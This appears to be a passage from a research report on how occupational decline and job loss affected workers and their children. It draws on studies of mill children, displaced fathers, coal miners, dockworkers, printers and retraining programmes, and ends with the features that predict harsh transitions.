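How much schooling children lost depended on when they started work. In the 1820s the law allowed children in cotton mills to work 69 hours a week, required no schooling for most of them, and provided no inspectors. The 1833 act barred children under 9 from textile mills and limited those aged 9 to 12 to 48 hours a week, with two hours of school a day. An 1844 act lowered the starting age to 8, cut the working day for children under 13 to six and a half hours, and raised their schooling to three hours. At 13 a child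 could work full time and leave school.

A child who started at the mill in 1825 could grow up with almost no schooling. After 1844, mill children had fifteen hours of school a week after their morning shifts. This was a poor substitute for full-time schooling, but a mill child may still have spent more time in class than a brother who wound yarn for his parents at home, because the factory acts did not cover work done at home and elementary education did not become compulsory until the 1870s.

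Many mill children probably stayed in factory work as adults. Employers wanted children partly to train them early in punctuality and routine, according to You and Tertzakian, and the owners of Quarry Bank mill preferred to keep former child workers and hire their children. In 1851 the mill's part-time children wound yarn or helped with carding and spinning, and none worked in the weaving rooms. Those rooms employed 99 women and girls and 41 men and boys, all apparently aged 13 or over. If other mills were similar, a hand weaver's daughter was more likely than his son to end up weaving by machine.

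The mills' records list parents' names but not their occupations, so they do not show how many of the children came from weaving families. The census does list occupations, but using it to count weaving families with children in the mills would miss many, because it left out the work of many of the youngest. You and Tertzakian found 184 part-time child workers from the two firms in the 1851 census, which listed 68 of them without a job, nearly all as "scholar". Parents usually reported the older children's work and left out the younger ones'. In the Booth family, for example, the census listed Lydia, 15, and Charles, 14, as cotton factory workers, but Eliza, 12, and Mary, 9, only as scholars.

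### Children of displaced fathers

Modern tax and population records let economists follow both parents and their children. *The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement* (Oreopoulos, Page and Stevens, 2008) tracked more than 39,000 Canadian fathers and sons from 1978 to 1999. It compared sons whose fathers had lost a job when a firm closed with similar sons whose fathers had not. As adults, the sons of displaced men earned about 9 percent less a year and were more likely to receive unemployment insurance and social assistance. The earnings loss was concentrated among sons from the poorest families.

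That is a large effect, since the sons had not lost jobs themselves. But *Parental job loss and the education enrollment of youth* points out that the Canadian study could not establish why the fathers' job losses affected their sons.

A parent's job loss may affect children through their school results. Rege, Telle and Votruba (2007), in *Parental Job Loss and Children's School Performance*, studied 10,344 Norwegian pupils who finished lower secondary school, normally at 16, between 2003 and 2005. Each pupil's father had worked full time at an established plant when the pupil was about 12. Some of the plants lost more than 90 percent of their jobs over the next two years, and the rest did not shrink. The economists adjusted for both parents' age, education and income, and for differences between industries, municipalities and schools.

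In municipalities where unemployment was at least 3 percent, a father's plant closure lowered his child's average grade by 0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 6. This is 16 percent of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 44th percentile. Where unemployment was lower, closures had no clear effect. The estimate may be slightly too small, because it includes fathers who had left for another job before the plant closed.

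The harm did not seem to come from lost income, unemployment, divorce or moving house. When mothers lost their jobs, children's grades rose slightly, but in the published version of the study, Rege, Telle and Votruba (2011) report that this rise was not statistically significant. They suggest that losing the role of breadwinner distressed fathers and that this affected their children, while mothers who lost jobs spent more time on theirs. The results fit this explanation but do not test it directly.

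A much larger American study found much smaller effects. Hilger (2016), in *Parental Job Loss and Children's Long-Term Outcomes*, used tax records to examine 7 million layoffs of fathers whose children were between 12 and 29. The method relies on timing. A layoff when a child is 20 cannot affect whether that child went to college at 19, so families hit slightly later show what would have happened without the layoff:

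Effect of layoff = (enrolment when the father lost his job before the college decision − enrolment when he lost it afterwards) − (the same difference among children whose fathers kept their jobs)

The second subtraction removes changes between birth years that affected all children. Layoffs cut family income sharply, but they only slightly reduced college enrolment, the quality of the colleges children attended and their early earnings. Among families that had earned more than $40,000 a year, enrolment was about one percentage point lower.

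Hilger's explanation is that parents spend little of any extra income on college. Families with a child at college spent about $50 more a year on it for each extra $1,000 of annual income. At that rate, a father whose annual pay fell by $10,000 would cut his contribution by about $500 a year.

### Why the estimates disagree

The studies measure different outcomes at different ages, so they do not all contradict one another.

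| Study | Job loss | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oreopoulos and colleagues, Canada | Father's firm closed | Sons' adult earnings | About 9% lower |
| Rege and colleagues, Norway | Father's plant closed | Grades at about 16 | 16% of a standard deviation lower where unemployment was 3% or more |
| Hilger, United States | Father laid off | College enrolment and early earnings | Slightly lower |

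Hilger attributes the larger effects in studies of firm closures to selection. Even when a firm lays off everyone, its workers may have had less schooling or less secure careers than those at stable firms. If so, their sons would probably have earned less even if the firm had survived. This could explain part of the Canadian result, but it is a weaker objection to the Norwegian one. Rege and colleagues compared children within the same industries and schools and found harm only where jobs were scarce, a pattern that selection would not obviously produce.

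Comparing families by when the layoff happened does not settle the matter either. Pan and Ost (2014), in *The impact of parental layoff on higher education investment*, also compared American families that all had a layoff, some when the child was 15 to 17 and others when the child was 21 to 23. The two groups looked alike beforehand, but the children who were younger at the time of the layoff were much less likely to go to college. Hilger's estimate is the more reliable average because it is based on millions of families, so chance has little effect on it.

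But Hilger's average leaves out some of the children most at risk. Hilger excluded nearly a fifth of children because more than one man had claimed them on a tax return, often after a divorce and remarriage. These children were less likely to go to college, so Hilger acknowledges that the estimates may be too small. Hilger also didn't study layoffs that happened before a child was 12. Bingley, Cappellari and Ovidi, in *When it hurts the most*, found that plant closures in Denmark lowered test scores and high school enrolment most when the child was under two, especially in low-income families. But Carneiro, Salvanes and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood Shocks Across Ages and Human Capital Formation*, found that adolescence was the worst time.

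Effects on children's school results may also fade without lowering their adult pay. *Job losses and child outcomes* (Bratberg, Nilsen and Vaage, 2007) found no clear loss in the 1999–2001 earnings of Norwegians whose fathers had been displaced in 1986 or 1987. This fits the American result better than the Canadian one.

A father's job loss probably does little lasting harm to the average child but substantial harm to some. Hilger and Rege et al. agree that the loss of income was not the main problem. If the harm comes from the loss of the father's role, a family could suffer when his occupation disappears even if benefits replace his wages.

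### Children of the coalfields

British pits often closed in places where a displaced father had poor prospects, so the Norwegian results would predict worse grades for miners' children. The main evidence covers the children's health and wealth instead. *The Death of King Coal and the Scars of Deindustrialization* (Brey and Rueda, 2024) uses surveys that have followed people born in 1958 and 1970 through their lives to compare those exposed to pit closures in childhood with those who were not.

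The exposed children grew up in poorer households, accumulated less wealth as adults and had worse health throughout their lives. Their own children had worse health too. The two groups had the same outcomes before the closures, which makes it less likely that the coalfields were simply unhealthier to start with.

Few of the exposed children moved away, and those who did still had worse outcomes. Brey and Rueda tracked both those who left and those who stayed, so departures cannot explain their results. In Germany's Ruhr, by contrast, younger workers left after the mines closed and the region lost much of its skill, according to *Regional Economic Impacts of the Just Energy Transition* (2026).

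The estimates cover all children exposed to a closure, whether or not their fathers lost their jobs, so they combine miners' children with neighbours such as a shopkeeper's daughter in a pit village. They also reflect the earlier closures more than those that followed the 1984 strike, because people born in 1958 turned 16 in 1974 and those born in 1970 turned 16 in 1986, when many pits were still open. Miners who lost their jobs in the 1960s had a better chance of finding work at another pit than later miners did, so children who grew up during the final closures may have fared worse.

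When the pits closed, later school-leavers seem to have lost a route into education as well as a wage. *Education, work and social mobility in Britain's former coalfield communities*, an oral history study, describes five former miners who took substantial courses while still mining or just after leaving, and who moved up in their later careers. Such opportunities in the coalfields have since narrowed, especially for young men. These five successful careers don't show how many miners had similar chances.

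### Trades with no record of the children

No comparable evidence exists for the children of telephone operators, elevator operators, lamplighters or bootmakers. Feigenbaum and Gross recorded whether displaced telephone operators had children, but not how those children fared. The older career operators, who lost the most work, were often single, so few children may have been affected.

The parish replies of 1834 make hand spinners a partial exception, though they do not trace families. For lamplighters, the only evidence is Reinitz's recollection of eldest sons attending high school.

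## Did compensation, retraining or union agreements soften the loss?

Job guarantees protected workers in shrinking occupations better than other kinds of help did, but they covered only people who already had the job. Lump sums replaced part of the lost pay. Retraining raised earnings in some studies and had no measurable effect in others. Public spending on the British coalfields brought back only some of the jobs. There is good evidence on what employers and governments paid, but much weaker evidence on how the workers would have fared without the money.

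The main difficulty in judging whether these measures helped is that workers who won generous terms usually had other advantages too. Two New York cases were at opposite extremes. In 1974 the city's newspaper printers obtained jobs for life. Twenty years earlier, the American Safety Razor Company decided to move its Brooklyn factory to Virginia. According to Freeman's history of the city's unions, *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, the company agreed to severance pay and early retirement but withdrew the offer after the union kept campaigning against the move and workers occupied the plant. Six months after the factory closed, 74 percent of the members the union surveyed were unemployed.

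Most of the razor workers were women over forty, who would probably have struggled to find work even with severance pay. The printers had a union that could shut down the city's newspapers. If we compared the two groups, we would attribute the effects of these and other differences to the guarantee.

### The West Coast dockworkers

In the 1950s, union rules on the US West Coast docks set the size of work crews and limited how much cargo employers could lift at once. In October 1960 the dockworkers' union gave up most of these rules. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year, about 5 percent of their spending on dock labour, into a fund for five and a half years. With $1.5 million from an earlier deal, the fund came to $29 million.

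The employers also promised not to lay anyone off because of automation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966). If new methods cut the average work in a port below 35 hours a week, the fund would top up the men's pay, but not if hours fell because trade was poor. Men who reached 65 with 25 years' service received $7,920, or could take it in instalments if they retired as early as 62. At the 1960 rate of $2.82 an hour, that was about a year and a half of basic pay for a 35-hour week. Only fully registered men qualified.

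The table uses figures from *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling 1979), which counts bulk cargo at a fifth of its weight.

| Year | Cargo, million tons | Hours worked, millions | Labour cost per hour | Labour cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19.9 | 23.8 | $4.13 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 31.2 | 26.7 | $5.89 | $5.02 |
| 1970 | 39.5 | 19.7 | $6.94 | $3.46 |
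| 1977 | 56.5 | 12.0 | $15.53 | $3.31 |

The first agreement was hardly tested, because hours rose while it was in force. The Vietnam War kept the ports busy, and FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* reports that $13 million was left in the fund in 1966. The union used most of it to pay about 10,000 men bonuses of $1,200 each. Its leaders then accepted a new contract that raised the retirement payment to $13,000 and dropped the weekly guarantee. Hours fell by a quarter over the next four years.

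A 134-day strike in 1971 and 1972 brought the pay guarantee back. According to the *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975*, fully registered (class A) men were entitled to 36 hours' pay a week and the more junior class B men to 18. The employers capped their liability at $5.2 million a year, or about $350 for each of the 15,000 strikers. In 1973 the employers agreed to cut the registered workforce only by attrition.

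Air Freight News reports that Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, concluded in 1979 that membership had fallen but nobody had been laid off and earnings had risen. Fairley was hardly neutral, but wage records support his claim about earnings. The Pacific Maritime Association's *1997 Annual Report* (1997) lists a basic rate of $2.82 an hour in 1960 and $8.37 in 1977, a period in which consumer prices roughly doubled. The number of workers under the contract fell from about 18,000 in 1958 to 13,000 in 1973, or about 2 percent a year, slow enough that deaths and retirements could explain it.

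Weir (2012), in *Effects of automation in the lives of longshoremen*, is much more critical, arguing that few men collected the retirement money because the average dockworker died between 58 and 60. That is hard to reconcile with Weir's statement that the average class A man in San Francisco was over 55 by 1966. Weir is more persuasive about the class B men, who were outside the deal. They paid union dues but could not join the union, and they had to do the heavy work in the ships' holds.

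The coast agreement did not cover Hawaiian dockworkers. One told Weir that the workforce at his port, Hilo, had fallen from 370 men to 35. He had lost his job there in 1958 and received $850 to move his family to the mainland.

### Printers, New York dockworkers and coal miners

Dockworkers in New York won a different guarantee in 1964. Employers promised 1,600 hours' pay a year to every man who regularly reported for work, and funded it with a charge on each ton of cargo. The number of dockworkers and cargo checkers at the port fell from 21,600 in 1970 to about 13,100 in 1980, or 5 percent a year. Freeman writes that these men lived out their careers in security. That is plausible, but the claim is based on the terms of the contracts, not on records of what individuals earned.

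The printers' 1974 contract ran for eleven years and covered all 1,800 regular and substitute printers at the Daily News and the New York Times. It let the newspapers automate without limit and shrink the workforce by attrition. The newspapers offered $2,500 to anyone who retired and gave every printer six months' paid leave. Within a few years computers had nearly emptied the composing rooms, but the printers kept their wages, unlike displaced telephone operators and miners.

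The US coal agreement of 1950 protected existing workers far less. John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, accepted machines in return for high pay and a royalty of 30 cents a ton, which paid for pensions and medical care. Over the next ten years, output of bituminous coal (the main kind mined in the United States) fell by about a fifth, while employment fell from about 416,000 to 170,000. Jobs disappeared at almost 9 percent a year, far too fast for deaths and retirements to account for the whole decline.

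Because the companies paid into the miners' fund by the ton, its income held up much better than the number of miners did. But in 1960 the fund withdrew medical cover from miners who had been out of work for more than a year. The men who kept their jobs shared the gains from mechanisation, but many of those who lost them were left worse off. The dockworkers did better mainly because their employers had also promised not to dismiss them.

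### Did the deals shut out the next generation?

Freeman argues that New York's unions protected their members but could not preserve jobs for the people who came after them. This is true of printing, where the newspapers had almost no reason to train new printers. But the guarantee did not destroy those jobs, because without it the newspapers would have installed the same machines and dismissed their printers, and young people would still have found no work in the trade. Nobody seems to have measured what the young people who might have become printers earned instead.

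On the West Coast docks, hiring slowed for years but the trade did not close. The Pacific Maritime Association's *2023 PMA Annual Report* (2023) reports that the registered workforce has grown 59 percent since 2002. Full-time registered dockworkers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025). The employers publish these figures partly to defend automation, and the average leaves out anyone still waiting for registration. Even so, later workers clearly got into the trade, at very good pay.

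The difference probably had more to do with demand than with the contracts. Trade across the Pacific kept growing, so the ports eventually needed more workers even with cranes and containers. Newspapers had no comparable growth to offset the labor that computers saved in typesetting.

### Redundancy money for British miners

In 1984 Britain's publicly owned National Coal Board offered miners under 50 a lump sum of £1,000 for each year of service if they left, with the government bearing most of the cost. A miner with twenty years' service could receive £20,000, worth about £38,000 in 2000 prices.

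Rud and colleagues' estimates of the miners' lost earnings range from about £64,000 to £100,000 in 2000 prices, so the payment would have replaced two-fifths to three-fifths of a typical loss. In practice it was worth somewhat more, because redundancy money, unlike wages, was largely tax-free.

The payments made miners less poor, but they could not replace a job. It is hard to tell whether they helped or hindered the search for work, because nearly every miner who left was entitled to something, so there is no obvious group to compare them with. Payments rose with service, so a man of 28 with ten years in the pit received half as much as a man with twenty, though the younger man had many more years of lower wages ahead. Many strikers objected that a miner who took the money was selling a job that belonged to the next generation.

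### Early retirement in Germany and the United States

Germany gradually closed its hard coal mines, which employed more than 600,000 people in 1957. The last one closed in December 2018. In 2007 the federal government, the coal states, the company and the union agreed to end mining in 2018 without compulsory redundancies. Underground workers could leave from the age of 50 with an allowance that lasted up to five years, until their miners' pension began. The federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid for the allowance.

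Early retirement lets an occupation shrink much faster than ordinary attrition does. Suppose a workforce is spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 60, so that 2.5 percent normally retire each year. If the employer lets everyone over 50 retire, a quarter can leave at once, and after that one in thirty of those remaining reaches the new retirement age each year. This helps explain how the German lignite industry could lose about 7 percent of its jobs a year with few dismissals.

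This approach probably removed much of the harm. Haywood and colleagues traced most of the cost of losing a lignite job to less secure work elsewhere, which men with an allowance until their pension did not face. But they estimated what a dismissal would have cost and did not measure how the early retirees fared. Taxpayers paid a large part of the bill.

Early retirement can save younger workers' jobs, but it can also use up the money for their pensions. An American oil refinery offered extra money to men over 51 who volunteered to leave, and each one who accepted saved a younger man's job. About one in six of the workers who left had volunteered. A man of 56 with 25 years' service could collect about $5,500, or 46 weeks' pay. Another plant closed, and the company paid pensions to 375 people, most of whom had retired early, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Case Studies of Displaced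 Workers*. That left too little in the pension fund for everyone else. Workers in their fifties lost much of the pension they had built up, and those under 50 lost all of it.

### Why so few displaced workers retrained in the 1960s

The same bureau surveyed nearly 3,000 workers from five layoffs between 1960 and 1962, at plants making products such as glass jars and car parts. Six to 21 months after the layoffs, two-thirds had jobs, nearly a quarter were looking for work, and a tenth had stopped looking. In each of the five groups, more than half of those with new jobs earned less per hour than before, and at least a quarter had taken a cut of 20 percent or more.

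Only 2 to 7 percent of the displaced workers took a retraining course, although a large majority said they would be interested if it were free. One company announced a $100,000 retraining fund and never used it. About 30 percent of its displaced workers had registered, but the company decided that more than 70 percent of those had no reasonable prospect of a job afterwards because of their age, schooling or test scores. Full-time trainees would also have lost their unemployment benefits.

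The layoffs have the same selection problem. The refinery did more for its displaced workers than the other employers did, providing severance pay, an employment office and help with agency fees, but its displaced workers were also the youngest. About a fifth were 45 or over, compared with 94 percent at the plant with the oldest, and in every case unemployment was markedly higher among older workers. If the refinery's men found work sooner, either their age or the help could explain it.

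Older workers were better candidates for retraining than employers assumed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industrial Retraining Programs for Technological Change* compared test results for about 2,200 employees at four firms, including telephone operators learning to record calls on punch cards. Younger trainees did better on average, but the scores overlapped widely, and in some of the longer courses older trainees often did as well or better. Much of the gap seemed to come from schooling, since it narrowed among people with similar education.

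These trainees had an advantage over displaced workers because their employers had kept them on. Of the about 100 firms that the researchers approached, only these four had usable records, and firms that track their trainees may train them better.

### A carpet mill in a small town

Training helps little where nobody is hiring. Between 1960 and 1962, a carpet mill in the north-eastern United States cut its workforce by almost half, in a city of fewer than 30,000 people with no other carpet mill within 150 miles. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Weathering Layoffs in a Small Community* (1966) draws on interviews with 160 of the 794 displaced workers in April 1963, when local unemployment was above 10 percent.

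The workers had spent 45 percent of their time in the labour force unemployed, and one in eight had found no work at all. Those who found work earned only 7 percent less per week worked than at the mill. Averaged over the whole period since the layoff, however, their wages were no more than 75 percent of what they had been, so gaps between jobs caused most of the loss.

The workers received mainly unemployment benefit and first claim on any vacancy at the mill in their old kind of work. For about two-thirds of them, the benefit and any wages they could earn, often combined with a spouse's pay, covered the family's living expenses. The rest relied chiefly on savings. More than three-quarters of the workers were unwilling to take a job beyond commuting distance. Many owned their homes, and many had a spouse working locally, so moving could have cost the household its remaining wage.

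### Modern trials of training

Later researchers have dealt with selection much better. In a 2005 study of displaced workers in Washington State, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan estimated that a year of community college raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. Technical, mathematical and scientific courses accounted for most of the gain. For a miner earning 80 percent as much as the control group, a 9 percent rise would bring him to about 87 percent, closing about a third of the gap.

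The people in that study chose to enrol, so the economists had to adjust for differences between them and those who did not. In a US government trial, officials avoided this problem by randomly choosing which job seekers in 28 local areas, including displaced workers, could receive public money for training. Fortson and colleagues reported in 2017 that access to the money had not raised earnings after 30 months. However, many people without it found other ways to pay for courses, which would hide some of the benefit, and 30 months is a short follow-up when a course can take a year or two.

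Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) studied an American programme for workers displaced by foreign competition, which pays for training and extends unemployment benefits while they study. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, so whether a group of workers got help depended partly on who handled its case. Workers who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly gain had largely faded by the end. The estimate covers the whole package, so some of the gain may have come from the extended benefits as well as the training.

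Timing helps to reconcile these results. Card, Kluve and Weber combined more than 200 studies of employment programmes in 2018 and found average effects close to zero in the first year and larger ones after two or three years, especially for training. Trainees have less time to look for work during the course, so a programme can look useless at first and still help later. A worker of 58 may retire before seeing the benefit.

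### Rebuilding the coalfields

Britain also spent public money on places that had lost their pits. From the 1990s, government agencies cleared old colliery sites and built roads and business parks, and a charitable trust funded training and community projects. Towns qualified because they had depended on coal, so the money did not necessarily reach former miners.

By the early 2000s, male employment in other coalfield industries had grown enough to replace about 60 percent of the coal jobs lost since 1981, according to Beatty, Fothergill and Powell. National economic growth created some of the new jobs, and newcomers and school-leavers took others. A miner who was 50 when his pit closed in 1985 was nearly 70 by the early 2000s.

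The towns remained short of work. *The State of the Coalfields*, a 2014 report by Foden, Fothergill and Gore, counted 50 jobs in the coalfields for every 100 residents of working age, compared with 67 nationally. This does not prove that regeneration failed, because governments send money to the places in the worst condition, and those places would probably have lagged behind without it. A fairer test would compare coalfields that received the money early with similar ones that received it late.

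## Which features separated harsh transitions from soft ones?

Workers lost most when they were older, when unemployment was high, and when few employers nearby would hire them at similar pay. The evidence is strongest for these three features, although nobody could have predicted the high unemployment. Skill, speed and location also mattered, but the evidence on them is more mixed.

| Case | Cause | Adjustment time | Pay | Deaths | Next generation | Quality of evidence |
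|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers, Britain | Too many weavers and lost exports, then power looms | About 50 years from the first fall in pay until the trade had nearly gone | Fell by two-thirds to five-sixths | Unknown | Some children worked in mills; adult outcomes unknown | Good on average pay, poor on individuals |
| Telephone operators, United States | Dialling | Older operators still behind after 10 years | Those in work were in occupations paying 5–6% less; own pay unknown | Unknown | No detectable fall in later cohorts' employment; own children unknown | Strong on jobs, weak on pay |
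| Elevator operators, United States | Push-button elevators | Unknown; 62% of the jobs went in 20 years | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Thin |
| Lamplighters | Clockwork timers and electric light | Unknown; New York's jobs went in about 12 years | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Thin |
| Coal miners, Britain | Pits closed after the government withdrew support | Total earnings still about 30% lower after 15 years | 40% lower at first in new jobs, 20% lower after 15 years | Unknown | Children exposed to earlier closures had less wealth and worse health as adults | Strong on pay, weaker on the rest |

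Nobody has measured deaths in any of the five occupations, or pay among elevator operators and lamplighters. Only the other three cases can show whether a feature went with a harsh outcome, so much of the evidence has to come from studies of ordinary layoffs and closures.

### Age and years in the trade

Age has the most consistent support, partly because outcomes differed by age even among people who lost the same job at the same time. Operators over 25 lost more work than younger ones after a cutover, and older miners lost more pay than younger miners.

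*The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2023) compared Swedish workers who lost their jobs when their workplaces closed with similar workers whose workplaces stayed open. Displaced workers earned 24 percent less on average a year later, and about a third of that loss remained after ten years. Older workers lost more at every level of schooling. In the first year, young workers with a degree lost less than 10 percent of their earnings, while the oldest workers who had not finished secondary school lost over 40 percent.

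The effect of years in a trade is hard to separate from the effect of age. The quarter of Swedish workers with the largest losses had spent longer in their jobs and industries, but they were also older.

Age predicts yearly losses better than lifetime losses. A man of 58 has few working years left, which helps explain why the German lignite estimates were highest for men aged 31 to 49. Age may also matter less when a machine takes over the work completely. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) linked patents to records of individual American workers. Labour-saving technology predicted lower earnings and more job loss for all workers, whereas technology that made workers more productive mainly hurt those who were older or highly paid.

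Age is also one of the easiest features to see in advance, since employers know how old their workers are and how long they have worked for them. Forecasts still need to account for ageing, because a trade that stops hiring will have an older workforce by the time the last jobs go.

### The wider economy

Workers lose more when unemployment is high, as both the American layoff records and the British miners' earnings showed.

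A strong economy can keep losses quite small. *Heterogeneous Effects of Job Displacement on Earnings* (2020) estimates that Americans displaced in 1997 and 1998 earned 13 percent less than they would have in their old jobs. Only 14 percent were unemployed in 1998, and an estimated 45 percent were earning more than they would have if they had stayed. The 45 percent figure is less certain than the average loss because it assumes that each worker would have kept the same place in the earnings ranking.

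But a boom does not bring back demand for a particular trade. American coal workers' losses grew steadily from 2012 to 2019, while the economy expanded. Handloom weavers' pay also stayed low in the busy years of 1824 and 1825.

This feature is much more useful for explaining past transitions than for forecasting new ones. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that telephone companies timed their conversions by the demand for workers they expected, but the effect on operators depended on actual demand. An exchange that began preparing in 1928 would have let its operators go in 1930 or 1931, during the Depression. Forecasters can estimate how much worse a recession would make a transition, but they usually can't predict whether a recession will happen.

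### Similar-paying jobs nearby

Young women who reached working age after a cutover had a reasonable alternative in office work. In the wage data Feigenbaum and Gross used, typists, stenographers and office machine operators earned about as much as telephone operators. Alternatives also mattered for people already in a trade, as Turkish miners who found work at another mine had little or no lasting pay loss.

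Older operators lived in the same cities as the young women, near the same offices, yet many stopped working. Cotton mills were also hiring in the 1830s, but they preferred women and young people to hand weavers. Nearby jobs help displaced workers only if employers are willing to hire them, which a count of local vacancies doesn't measure.

A forecaster in 1920 could have seen that clerical work was growing, but would have found it much harder to predict which employers would want clerks. In 1910 the five industries with the most typists, stenographers and secretaries employed 63 percent of them. By 1940 the top five employed 46 percent, because the work had spread to other industries. Waitressing was also growing quickly in drugstores, which had not usually employed waitresses.

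A forecast based on the jobs available in 1920 would therefore have underestimated young women's prospects, because it would have left out new kinds of employer. It would also have included office jobs that firms were unlikely to offer older operators, and so overestimated their prospects.

### Occupation-specific skill and the wage premium

Displaced workers who change industry or occupation do worse than those who don't, according to studies by Neal (1995) and Huckfeldt (2022) that Rud and colleagues cite. This is the main reason to expect larger losses when an occupation disappears, since all its workers then have to change occupation.

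One cause of harsh transitions is that employers start asking for skills that displaced workers never learned. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 percent of the fall in Americans' earnings after job loss to technological change in the old occupation. They measured this change by the growth between 2007 and 2017 in the share of online job advertisements that listed computer or software skills, and compared it with displaced workers' earnings before and after job loss. Workers from the occupations where this share grew fastest lost the most, mainly because of the losses among those who left those occupations.

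The logic is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a skilled job pays 100, an updated version of it pays 110, and people who can't do the updated version have to take a job that pays 80. If a share s of displaced workers lack the new skills, then:

Average pay after displacement = 80 × s + 110 × (1 − s)

In this example, displaced workers lose pay on average only if s is more than a third. When the occupation disappears, workers have no updated job to return to, so s is 1 and average pay falls to 80.

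The American data can't test that last step. Braxton and Taska found that occupations with fast-rising computer requirements neither grew nor shrank on average, and their pay rose faster than in other occupations. The 45 percent therefore describes occupations that changed and survived. The role of switching is also uncertain, because people who leave an occupation may have been weaker workers in ways the data don't capture.

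Handloom weavers are the main evidence that workers could be harmed even when their trade took little skill. Their trade was easy to learn, which made their position worse because it kept out fewer competitors than a trade that takes years to learn.

Losing a wage premium can look the same as losing the value of a skill, and a lost premium probably explains part of the British miners' lasting pay gap. In Sweden, the industries whose workers lost most from closures also paid higher premiums. But Athey and colleagues found that earnings losses varied widely among people who lost their jobs in the same closure. The tenth of workers they predicted would do worst lost 40 percent of their earnings, and the tenth they predicted would do best lost 12 percent. A premium the employer paid to everybody cannot explain that difference.

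An observer can estimate a trade's wage premium before the trade declines by comparing its pay with that of similar workers elsewhere. It is harder to estimate what the trade's skills will be worth, because that depends on what other employers will want later. Braxton and Taska's measure uses job advertisements from 2017, so nobody could have calculated it in 2007.

### Speed compared with turnover

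When an occupation shrinks faster than workers normally leave it, employers have to dismiss people. It is less clear that the speed of decline determines how much each worker loses.

| Decline | Jobs lost each year | What is known about workers' losses |
|---|---|---|
| British handloom weavers, 1806–31 | None; the number rose | Pay fell by more than two-thirds |
| Declining Swedish occupations, 1985–2013 | At most 1.4% more than in other occupations | Earnings 2–5% lower |
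| American elevator operators, 1960s | 7% | Unknown |
| American coal workers, after 2011 | At least 7% | Those who left coal earned about 30% less per year worked |
| New York elevator operators, 1950–63 | 9% | Unknown |
| British handloom weavers, 1831–56 | 9% | Unknown for those who left |
| British coal miners, 1980–94 | 15% | Four to six years' pay |

The Swedish workers and the British miners fit the idea that slow decline is mild and fast decline is harsh. The weavers of 1806–31 do not, because they became poor even though their trade lost no jobs. Telephone operators fit it only partly, because the same sudden change hurt career operators much more than young ones.

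Employers can measure turnover before they automate, although turnover falls in a slump. The speed of change is harder to predict. A speaker who warned Congress around 1940 that dialling would soon be universal was wrong by more than thirty years. It was also hard to predict which towns would convert first. In Feigenbaum and Gross's data, a city's population, income, schooling, labour history and state together explain only about a quarter of the variation in which cities had converted by 1940. Operators learned the date only when local preparations began, two or three years before the switch.

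It is easier to forecast whether an occupation will grow or shrink than how fast. Edin and colleagues found that official American forecasts of employment growth from 1986 correlated strongly with what later happened to the same occupations in Sweden. A worker in 1986 could therefore have used such forecasts to help judge whether an occupation was likely to shrink.

### Geographic concentration

British pits were often the main employer in remote places, and the towns were still short of work decades after the pits closed. Swedish closures show a similar pattern among much smaller workplaces. Athey and colleagues compared the quarter of places where displaced workers lost most with the quarter where they lost least, after allowing for differences between workers. The worst places were about a seventh as densely populated as the best. They had 10.4 percent unemployment, compared with 6.3 percent,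 and 24 percent of their jobs were in manufacturing, compared with 11 percent.

Bad locations hurt already vulnerable workers most. Losing a job had almost no effect on whether people went to work in another commuting area, even among those with the largest losses, so moving did little to help.

Other cases weaken the argument that distance from jobs was the main problem. American coal workers who left both their area and their industry did no better than those who stayed. Hand spinning was spread across most of Britain, yet many women were left short of work when it disappeared because the new textile jobs were concentrated elsewhere.

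Employment records show how much a place depends on one industry years before any closure, so concentration is a useful warning. The records are much less useful for predicting where replacement jobs will appear, and the spinners suffered because of where those jobs were.

### Falling pay or lost jobs

Handloom weaving declined first through falling pay and mining through lost jobs, but the workers' losses were similar in size. A weaver in 1820 earned 41 percent of the 1806 rate. British miners earned 41 percent as much as the control group over their first fifteen years after leaving the pits, counting those without payroll jobs.

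The match is partly a coincidence. The weavers' figure is nominal pay at the end of a fourteen-year fall and has no control group, while the miners' figure is an average over the whole period. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that keeping their jobs protected weavers. Staying in the trade probably delayed their search for other work.

Pay can also rise while a trade shrinks, as it did for West Coast dockworkers, if a union controls entry and employers promise not to dismiss anyone. It may therefore be more useful to ask whether newcomers and machines can push down the pay of people already in the trade. An observer in 1800 could have seen that weavers were at risk, because they worked by the piece and anyone could buy a loom. But weavers are the only one of the five main cases in which pay collapsed before the jobs disappeared, so this feature has the weakest support.

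### Testing the features together

Features that look important one at a time may overlap. Athey and colleagues found more than thirty characteristics of workers, employers and places that changed the size of the loss when tested separately. They then used a machine learning method that considers all of them together. They predicted each person's loss using data from closures at other workplaces, and compared the predictions with actual losses.

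The tenth of workers predicted to fare worst lost 46 percent of their earnings in the first year, compared with 6 percent for the tenth predicted to fare best. Over seven years, the worst group lost 1.98 years of former pay, compared with 0.36 for the best group. People in the worst group mostly stopped working, while those nearer the middle more often took worse-paid jobs.

No single feature came close to explaining this range. The worst-affected quarter of 30-year-old graduates lost more than the least-affected quarter of 55-year-olds who had left school at the minimum age. When the economists used only two features to identify the most vulnerable people, the best pair was older age and a routine occupation.

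The economists also applied the method to closures in 2015 and 2016, after the period they had used to build it, and it still ranked workers correctly by the size of their losses. This is the best evidence that features visible before a job loss can predict who will suffer.

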